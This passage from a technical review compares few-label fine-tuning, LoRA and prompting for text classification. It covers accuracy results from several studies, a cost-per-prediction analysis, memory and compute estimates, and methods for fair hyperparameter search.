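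The small models may also have been undertrained when labels were few. Training stopped after at most 10 passes over the data, or 80 updates for 32 examples at a batch size of 4. In earlier work, many BERT runs failed with about 190 updates. Longer training might therefore have lowered the smaller break-even points.

Pecher and colleagues also trained Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B to produce the correct label after a prompt listing the options. They call this instruction-tuning, but it is pattern-based fine-tuning. With 10 labels, these models came close to their full-dataset scores, and with few labels they consistently beat the larger prompted models. The models with a new layer needed between 40 labels (on SNIPS) and 20,000 (on SST-2) to overtake them.

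This is the study's most encouraging result for pattern-based fine-tuning, but the models may not have learned much from the 10 labels. They also received examples in their prompts, and Pecher and colleagues attribute most of the difference between training-set sizes to those examples. The label counts also exclude validation data. The researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset for validation and used early stopping for these models.

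### How much tasks differ

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, covered more tasks with a larger model. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions, with 50 to 5,000 labels. Their validation sets were at most a fifth the size of the training set, so a model trained on 50 labels had at most 10 more for validation.

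Median accuracy across tasks was 49% without training, 67% with 50 labels, 78% with 200, 82% with 500 and 94% with 5,000. With up to 500 labels, repeating the experiments with two other seeds typically changed a task's accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

Some of the early improvement probably came from learning the answer format. Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the label exactly, and the untrained model scored 26% on RTE, about half the majority-class baseline. Comparing the probabilities of the label words instead might have given the untrained model a much higher score.

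To compare tasks, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the untrained model and 1 is the higher of human performance and the best fine-tuned result. They then measured the area under the curve of this score f against the number of labels n on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 f(x)\,dx, \qquad x = \frac{\log n}{\log 5000}$$

A high value means that a few labels bring most of the possible improvement. The values ranged from 0.17 for BoolQ to 0.77 for a task about the order of events in a day. A model can still be useful with few labels on a task with a low value. On BoolQ, the untrained model scored 85% and the best fine-tuned one 90%, so the slow improvement covered only 5 points.

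Je and Raffel also tried to predict this area from 32 labels, without any fine-tuning:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the tenth on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 of these.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each one, and take the median cosine similarity between pairs of gradients.
4. Convert the result into a predicted area with a linear regression fitted on other tasks.

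In the kernel account of fine-tuning, if the gradients for different examples point the same way, each new label helps with many other examples, so a few labels should be enough.

The method's average error was 0.086, compared with 0.124 to 0.133 for three simpler measures. But predicting the average of the other 29 tasks for each task would give an error of about 0.128, calculated from the published values, so the method reduces the error of an uninformed guess by about a third.

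An error of this size matters when it is converted into labels. Je and Raffel model the curve as

$$f(x) = x^{(1-\text{AUC})/\text{AUC}}$$

For a predicted area of 0.5, reaching 70% of the possible improvement takes about 390 labels. If the true area is 0.086 higher or lower, the number needed becomes 170 or 750. The prediction is still useful for deciding whether to label hundreds of examples or thousands. For a target of 90%, users who followed the prediction would label 701 more examples than necessary on average and need one extra training run. Labelling 5,000 from the start would produce 2,602 unnecessary labels. The regression has to be refitted for each new model, and fitting it here took 210 fine-tuning runs (30 tasks at seven sizes).

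### Replacing 24 published classifiers

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) tested a typed decision model, the newest alternative to fine-tuning. Such a model takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. This is similar to using a pattern and verbaliser with no training, except that the model is much stronger and is accessed through a commercial service. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers in 24 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences with one such model, Jev, and kept each paper's test data, label definitions and scoring.

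Jev scored higher than the published method, or at most half a point lower, on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on five of the six test sets with two labels and none of the five with more than 300. Three similar models from other companies mostly succeeded and failed on the same test sets.

The most important difference between the published methods was whether they had learned from the paper's own labels. Jev matched all eight methods that had not, but only four of the 38 that had. Two of those four used few-shot training, which makes them the closest cases in the study to the few-label setting, and the untrained Jev beat both by more than 5 points. On one of these two tasks, sorting language-processing papers into 21 topics, Jev scored 95.0%, against 89.3% for a model tuned on 5 examples, presumably per topic.

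### What a label name leaves out

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the strong model's 34 shortfalls against older fine-tuned models to annotation conventions, which are rules that annotators followed but the label's name doesn't state. For example, one hate speech dataset has the label "Incitement to Violence", which the annotators also used for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150.

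Labelled examples can teach such a rule even if nobody has written it down. In Schick and Schütze's pizza review example, by contrast, a few labels left the task ambiguous and a description made it clear.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Some of the better questions that an optimisation procedure had produced for Jev contained sentences stating a convention. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised scores by 2.5 points, so stating the conventions helps. But the full optimised questions raised scores by 14.4 points, and deleting the sentences from them lowered scores by only 1.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The classification of causes is also partly circular, because one reason for naming a convention as the cause was that an optimised question had stated a convention and improved accuracy.

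Labelled examples may provide information that is hard to put into words. In TB-Dense, a dataset about the order of events in news stories, annotators chose "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a specific answer. Jev's original question quoted this rule but scored only 54.3. Adjusting the probabilities to fit 400 labelled examples raised the score to 60.0 with the same question. The labels presumably reflected how often annotators chose "vague", which the written rule couldn't convey.

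### Training on about 500 labels

Šuppa and Kopčan then compared ways to use 500 training labels on 13 of the tasks where Jev had fallen short:

- **Optimised questions.** A language model writes many versions of the question, and a logistic regression learns to predict the label from Jev's answers. In six of the 13 cases, the selected questions also showed Jev eight similar labelled examples.
- **Small models.** This was the best of three methods on the validation set, which was nearly always full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large.
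- **LoRA.** They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to predict the token that stands for the correct option. This is pattern-based fine-tuning with a current model.

Each new method was measured by how much of the gap between untrained Jev and the published method it closed. For example, if untrained Jev scores 40, the published method 60 and the new method 55, the new method has closed 75% of the gap. The published methods had used full training sets. The median share of the gap closed was 72% for optimised questions, 59% for small models and 97% for LoRA. The table gives scores on six of the tasks.

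| Task | Untrained Jev | Optimised questions | Small model | LoRA, 27B | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events (TB-Dense) | 54.3 | 62.4 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| Opinion in a tweet | 60.7 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Type of hate speech | 41.9 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Purpose of an edit | 66.7 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Implied entailment | 76.8 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
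| Unsafe advice | 78.4 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |

Qwen trained with LoRA scored 3.7 points higher on average than Jev with optimised questions, and was significantly better on six of the 13 tasks. The researchers also compared the methods on the same model by having Qwen answer the questions optimised for Jev. LoRA training was significantly better on eight tasks and worse on none. This is good evidence that updating the weights can still improve a strong model, although questions optimised for Qwen might have narrowed the difference.

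Qwen tuned with LoRA outperformed the small models, but this is weaker evidence about patterns because Qwen has more than 60 times as many parameters as either of them. The LoRA results also come from a single seed. Longer training might have improved these results, since training took about 96 updates and the last of three passes over the data was often the best.

All three methods used more than 500 labels. Each also had 376 to 1,000 validation labels for choosing questions, models or settings, for a total of 876 to 1,500. The researchers had picked eight of the 13 tasks for their large gaps and developed the question search on those eight, including their test data. But on the other five, which were chosen by a fixed rule, the medians were almost the same (72%, 58% and 100%).

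### The cost of each prediction

A small fine-tuned model can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a prompted large model, because it is cheap to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prices from January 2026. The table shows the most accurate model of each kind, with F1 scores and cost per million predictions. IMDB is a set of film reviews.

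| Dataset | Training labels | Fine-tuned F1 | Cost | Prompted F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 94.8 | $33 | 96.5 | $2,120 |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | $8 | 94.4 | $600 |
| AG's News | 120,000 | 94.6 | $10 | 91.4 | $441 |
| DBPedia | 560,000 | 99.4 | $7 | 98.8 | $752 |

The fine-tuned models cost 44 to 107 times less per prediction. They were usually faster too, except on the long IMDB reviews, where GPT-4o took a median of 345 milliseconds and RoBERTa took 622.

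These figures leave out labelling and training, which a user pays for before the first prediction. If labelling costs A, a prompted prediction costs c_P and a fine-tuned one c_F, labelling pays for itself after

$$\frac{A}{c_P - c_F}$$

predictions. At an assumed 10 cents per label, the 120,000 labels for AG's News would cost $12,000 and take about 28 million predictions to recover. With 500 labels it would take about 116,000, if a model trained on so few were accurate enough. Cheaper prompting raises these numbers. Jev cost Šuppa and Kopčan a median of about $50 per million predictions, and at that price 500 labels would pay for themselves only after 1.25 million.

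### Task selection and test data in pretraining

None of these studies sampled tasks at random. Je and Raffel needed tasks with a known human score and, in most cases, thousands of labels, which favours established benchmarks. Šuppa and Kopčan selected their 24 papers by hand and expected 15 of them to be hard for Jev, so the share of 12 in 46 doesn't estimate how often a prompt is enough in general. Publication may add a bias in the same direction, since researchers have little reason to publish a fine-tuned classifier that a simple prompt can match.

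Public benchmarks can also end up in pretraining data, and a model that has seen the test answers will score higher than it would on a new task. Pecher and colleagues suspected this for Llama 3 on SNIPS, where in-context learning did about as well as fine-tuning despite doing badly on some other datasets, but they couldn't confirm it. Šuppa and Kopčan didn't test for it. If it happened, the prompted models had an unfair advantage, and the break-even points in these studies are too high for a new task. Comparisons within one model, such as Qwen with and without LoRA, are less affected because both versions had the same pretraining.

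### From 500 labels to 16

Results with 500 labels are a poor guide to results with 16. Šuppa and Kopčan refitted the logistic regression on fewer labels while keeping the questions they had already optimised. In the seven cases where the questions given to Jev contained no labelled examples, the median share of the gap closed was 57% with 400 labels, 42% with 250, 10% with 100 and slightly below zero with 50. Even the result with 50 labels benefits from questions optimised with hundreds of labels.

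The direct evidence with very few labels comes from older models, such as Gemma-2. With 30 examples, Gemma-2 did best when Bornschein and colleagues combined fine-tuning with in-context learning. The models that Pecher and colleagues trained on 10 labels date from 2023 or earlier. None of these studies fine-tuned a model from 2026 on 16 labels and compared it with the same model prompted with those labels.

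If unstated conventions are the main reason to fine-tune a strong model, 16 labels will often be too few to reveal them. In the hate-speech dataset, 150 of the 900 test posts had the label "Incitement to Violence", and Jev must have missed at least 65 of them. If the training posts are similar, a random sample of 16 would contain about one post of the kind Jev missed, compared with about 36 in a random sample of 500.

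## What thorough testing costs

Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 short examples cost about ten cents at January 2026 prices. A study needs thousands of such runs to separate real effects from luck, and scoring the trained models can cost far more than training them. Still, many of the missing experiments would have been cheap, so cost explains only some of the gaps in the evidence.

### How many runs a modest study takes

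Suppose a researcher wants to measure how well pattern-based fine-tuning works with 32 labels. A modest design might include:

- six settings (three learning rates and two training lengths)
- four random splits of the labels into 16 for training and 16 for validation, to choose among the settings
- ten data seeds, enough by the earlier formula to detect a 5-point difference if the standard deviation is 4 points
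- three tasks
- four model sizes

That makes 6 × 4 × 10 × 3 × 4 = 2,880 runs. Retraining on all 32 labels with the chosen setting adds one run for each seed, task and size, which is 120 more, for a total of 3,000. This covers one method, one pattern and one value of N. Comparing two methods with three patterns at three values of N would take 18 times as many runs, or 54,000.

Researchers limit the number of runs in different ways. Mosbach and colleagues used one pattern and one learning rate to fine-tune 210 OPT models, covering seven sizes, three datasets and ten draws of 16 examples. Testing six settings with four splits would have raised this to 5,250 runs. Bornschein and colleagues searched 15 settings on 23 reasoning tasks with three model sizes, but used only five seeds. That comes to 5,175 runs for ordinary fine-tuning and as many again for fine-tuning combined with in-context learning.

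### Training and scoring one model

A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it reads. Reading D tokens with P parameters therefore takes about 2PD operations. Training takes about 6PD, because backpropagation costs twice as much as the forward pass. With N training examples, E passes, T test examples and the same text length throughout, the ratio is

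$$\frac{\text{cost of scoring}}{\text{cost of training}} = \frac{2PT}{6PNE} = \frac{T}{3NE}$$

Training a model with 30 billion parameters for 40 passes over 16 examples of 100 tokens each processes 64,000 tokens and takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Scoring it on 10,000 test examples of the same length, a third of HANS, processes a million tokens and takes 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, about five times as many. This ratio doesn't depend on model size or text length. With 128 training examples, scoring would take about two-thirds as many operations as training.

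Scoring the model after every pass takes 40 times as much compute as scoring it once, or about 208 times as much as training. Choosing a checkpoint by its HANS accuracy requires something like this, but a small screening set avoids most of the compute. Mosbach and colleagues could tell good OPT-13B checkpoints from bad ones with 50 HANS examples. Scoring 40 checkpoints on 50 examples each, and only the chosen one on all 10,000, takes 12,000 predictions instead of 400,000.

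Bornschein and colleagues report that scoring on test sets typically took half to two-thirds of their runtime, although they used only about 100 test examples at six points in each run. The formula gives such a large share only for their shortest runs. With 150 training examples, 600 test predictions make up 57% of the arithmetic if the model takes one gradient step per example, but 8% if it takes 15. The difference is probably because their models wrote out the answers to the reasoning questions one token at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently than reading a whole text at once. A pattern-based classifier only has to read the text and compare the label words, so the formula should be more accurate for it.

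### Memory and the 30-billion limit

Full fine-tuning also needs enough GPU memory to hold several numbers for every weight. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the count for Adam with mostly 16-bit arithmetic:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, at 32 bits | 8 |
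| Total | 16 |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. For 30 billion parameters, it comes to 480 GB, not including the values from the forward pass that backpropagation needs. Those values can take up a lot of memory. The count gives 24 GB for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, but *ZeRO* reports that a 32 GB GPU could not train the model with standard software.

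Mosbach and colleagues say that OPT-30B was the largest model they could fit on their eight A100 GPUs, which had 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. If they stored the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the model took up 480 GB and left 160 GB for everything else. OPT-66B, the next model in the family, would have needed 1,056 GB.

LoRA avoids most of this memory use because the frozen weights need no gradients, precise copies or running averages. The weights of a 30-billion-parameter model then take 60 GB. If the added matrices have 150 million parameters, they need another 2.4 GB, so the model could fit on one 80 GB GPU with short texts. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU. This is possible if the frozen weights take only 4 bits each, or about 33 GB in total.

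*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports cutting the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is exactly 2 bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning would need 2.8 TB at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, so the paper's baseline presumably used a setup that needs less memory. Compared with the usual setup, LoRA's saving would be about eightfold.

LoRA reduces the disk space needed for checkpoints even more. Forty checkpoints of a fully fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model take 2.4 TB at 16 bits per weight. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced each checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

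The saving in computation is smaller. Of the six operations per parameter and token, two are for the forward pass, two carry the gradient back through the layers and two compute the gradients of the weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the last two, which leaves 67% of the computation, the figure that Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* also gives. On GPT-3, the measured speed-up was 25%. Scoring takes as much computation as before, so in the case with 16 training examples, it now takes almost eight times as much as training.

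### What it cost in 2022 to train T-Few and SetFit models

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* reports measured costs for T-Few, a method that adapts the 11-billion-parameter version of T0. T-Few freezes the model and learns vectors that multiply some of its internal values. It uses the same settings for every task, with 1,000 updates and batches of eight.

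One T-Few training run took about half an hour on an A100 and cost about $2. On nine tasks with 20 to 70 labels each, T-Few reached a median accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 66.6% for in-context learning with GPT-3. Training took 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, the same number as 20 GPT-3 predictions with 41 examples in the prompt. This assumes that GPT-3 processes the 41 examples again for every prediction. If it stored the results and reused them, training would take as many operations as about 750 predictions, which is still few for a classifier in regular use.

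Dividing the operation count by the time gives about 15 trillion operations per second, roughly 5% of the A100's theoretical maximum. At that rate, the 30-billion-parameter example would take 13 GPU-minutes to train, 67 minutes to score once and 44 hours to score after every pass. The scoring times are probably too long, because scoring can use larger batches, but these estimates are more realistic than ones based on the maximum speed.

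The $2 figure also excludes the cost of developing T-Few. Pretraining the added vectors used 200 times as many examples as one few-shot run, though it only has to be done once. Testing a design on nine tasks with five training sets each takes 45 runs, or $90 at $2 per run. To save computation, the researchers made their design choices on the 3-billion-parameter T0 and then applied them to the larger model.

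SetFit, from *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, takes even less compute and uses no pattern. It starts from a model that turns each text into a vector. Training on pairs of labelled texts moves their vectors closer together if the labels match and further apart if they differ. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the vector. Eight labelled texts form 28 pairs, so a few labels provide many training examples.

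With eight labels per class, training a 110-million-parameter model with SetFit took about 30 seconds and cost 2.5 cents. Training the 3-billion-parameter T0 with T-Few took 700 seconds and cost 70 cents. The table gives average scores over five datasets.

| Method | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 43.0 | 69.7 |
| ADAPET | 58.3 | 73.8 |
| T-Few, 3 billion parameters | 63.4 | 70.3 |
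| SetFit | 62.3 | 75.3 |

All five datasets classify single texts, so the result is little evidence about entailment, where patterns have helped most. The comparison also leaves out the stronger version of T-Few, which the SetFit researchers could not run because it needed an 80 GB GPU.

### What the same work costs in 2026

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, fine-tunes models with LoRA and charges by the token. skills.sh's *tinker training cost* lists Tinker's prices from 5 January 2026. For Qwen3-32B, a million tokens cost $1.47 to train on and $0.49 to read. The 16-example run above would cost 9 cents to train and 49 cents to score on 10,000 examples.

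The next table shows what the 3,000-run design would cost at these prices if every model had 32 billion parameters. A real study with four model sizes would cost less.

| Work | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training all 3,000 models | 200 million | $294 |
| Scoring only the 120 final models | 120 million | $59 |
| Scoring all 3,000 models | 3 billion | $1,470 |
| Scoring all 3,000 after every pass | 120 billion | $58,800 |

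A careful study of short texts can be affordable, at about $350, if the researcher chooses settings on the small validation sets and uses the test set only at the end. Scoring every run on the test set would raise the bill to about $59,000, or to over a million dollars with 54,000 runs.

Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing* that the price of training Qwen3-8B later rose, in July, from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens. Huynh, who writes for a cloud computing company, also estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs for small models that users could train on their own.

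In-context learning has no training cost but requires a longer prompt for every test prediction. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $0.30 per million tokens for the model Inkling 2 Small, and $0.03 for tokens already processed and stored. With 16 examples in the prompt, 10,000 predictions would cost $5.10 without the lower rate for stored tokens and about $0.78 with it. At the same base price, a fine-tuned model would cost $0.30, since it processes only the new text.

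### When the better method depends on the budget

A researcher who tries 50 settings will usually find a better one than a researcher who tries three. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed reporting the best validation score that a method can be expected to reach after n trials. If someone has already run a random search, the estimate needs no new runs:

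$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( \hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n \right)$$

Here P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of completed trials that scored v or less. Raising it to the power n gives the probability that n random draws from those trials all score v or less. Subtracting the second term leaves the probability that the best draw scores exactly v.

Suppose four trials of method A score 68, 70, 70 and 72, and four trials of method B score 50, 60, 70 and 78. If we draw two of B's scores at random with replacement (n = 2), the best is 60 with probability (2/4)² − (1/4)² = 3/16. The probabilities for 50, 70 and 78 are 1/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best score is 70.4.

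| Trials | A, formula | B, formula | A, unbiased | B, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 71.5 | 76.0 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

By the formula, A is better with one or two trials, and B is better with more. But the formula can draw the same trial twice, which makes its estimates too low on average. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derived an unbiased alternative. The last two columns remove the bias by averaging the best score over every set of n different trials. B is then better from two trials on, so with this few trials the choice of estimate can change whether A or B ranks higher.

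Dodge and colleagues found similar reversals in real experiments. On movie reviews with five grades of sentiment, logistic regression beat a small neural network for budgets of up to about 10 trials, after which the network did better. Each trial took 39 seconds on a GPU for the network and 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression, so logistic regression would stay ahead for longer if the budget were measured in seconds. In another experiment, with the early pretrained language model ELMo, keeping the model frozen was best for budgets between six hours and a day, while fine-tuning it was best for a budget of ten days.

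With 16 validation examples, a curve of the best validation score against the number of trials would be misleading, because keeping the highest score biases it upward, and this bias grows with more trials. A few-shot researcher could instead plot the test accuracy of the setting with the highest validation score at each budget.

### Cheaper ways to search

The prequential method of Bornschein and colleagues needs only one run per setting, which would reduce the 3,000-run design to 720 runs. When the score is the loss, testing the model on each example before training on it takes no extra computation, because the first training step calculates the loss anyway. Each run also passes through smaller training-set sizes, so it can give results for several values of N.

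Searching fewer values also saves runs. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported that, in sweeps on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning and changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. A search over five learning rates and five ranks could therefore start with five runs at one rank instead of 25.

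The usual version of LoRA divides the product of its two matrices by the rank, so the expected first change to the model is the same at every rank. This argument applies best to short training, so it may hold for few-shot learning, but the sweeps used much larger datasets. Under the tenfold rule, a learning rate to try for OPT with LoRA is 0.0001, but Mosbach and colleagues list only 0.00001.

LoRA also makes it easier to share hardware. One server can hold a single copy of the pretrained model with many sets of added matrices and run them in the same batch, so a researcher can score many trained models without loading each one separately. Lee and colleagues cite other systems that speed up LoRA training during a search, and algorithms that use earlier results to pick the next setting. Such algorithms can find good settings sooner, but Dodge and colleagues warn that they are generally harder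 to reproduce and to run in parallel. The formula for the expected best score also doesn't apply to them, because it assumes independent trials.

### Gaps due to cost and gaps due to habit

Mosbach and colleagues did not fully fine-tune OPT-66B or OPT-175B because it would have taken too much memory. OPT-175B would have needed 35 of their GPUs just to hold the 16 bytes per parameter. They left out GPT-3 because its owner offered fine-tuning as a service but did not disclose the method, which made a fair comparison impossible.

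The comparison with in-context learning stopped at 30 billion parameters partly because they chose to train all the weights. With LoRA, they could have tested a larger model. The frozen weights of OPT-66B take 132 GB, well within their 640 GB of GPU memory, and in their own test on RTE, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning.

The computation required doesn't explain the single learning rate either. The six OPT models below 30 billion parameters have 24 billion between them, so trying another rate on all six would have taken less computation than trying it on OPT-30B alone. The two missing combinations of data and training length (16 examples for 160 updates and 128 examples for 40) would also have taken little computation. For one draw with OPT-13B and texts of 100 tokens, they take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations together, little more than one T-Few run.

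The missing comparison on recent models is also affordable for a research project. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 16 labels for each combination of six settings, ten draws and three tasks would have cost about $17 in January 2026, and scoring each of the 180 resulting models on 10,000 examples would have cost another $88. Prompting the same model with the same examples would have added about $250 without a discount for stored tokens. These sums exclude the researchers' time, and longer texts would raise them in proportion.

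Habit is an even better explanation for why papers leave out details of the runs they did, since reporting the number of hyperparameter trials and the range of values searched takes no extra computation. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from a 2018 conference on language processing. Only 10% gave the number of trials, 8% the range of values and 14% the running time. The LoRA papers that compared methods at one fixed learning rate suggest that hyperparameter search is still often an afterthought.
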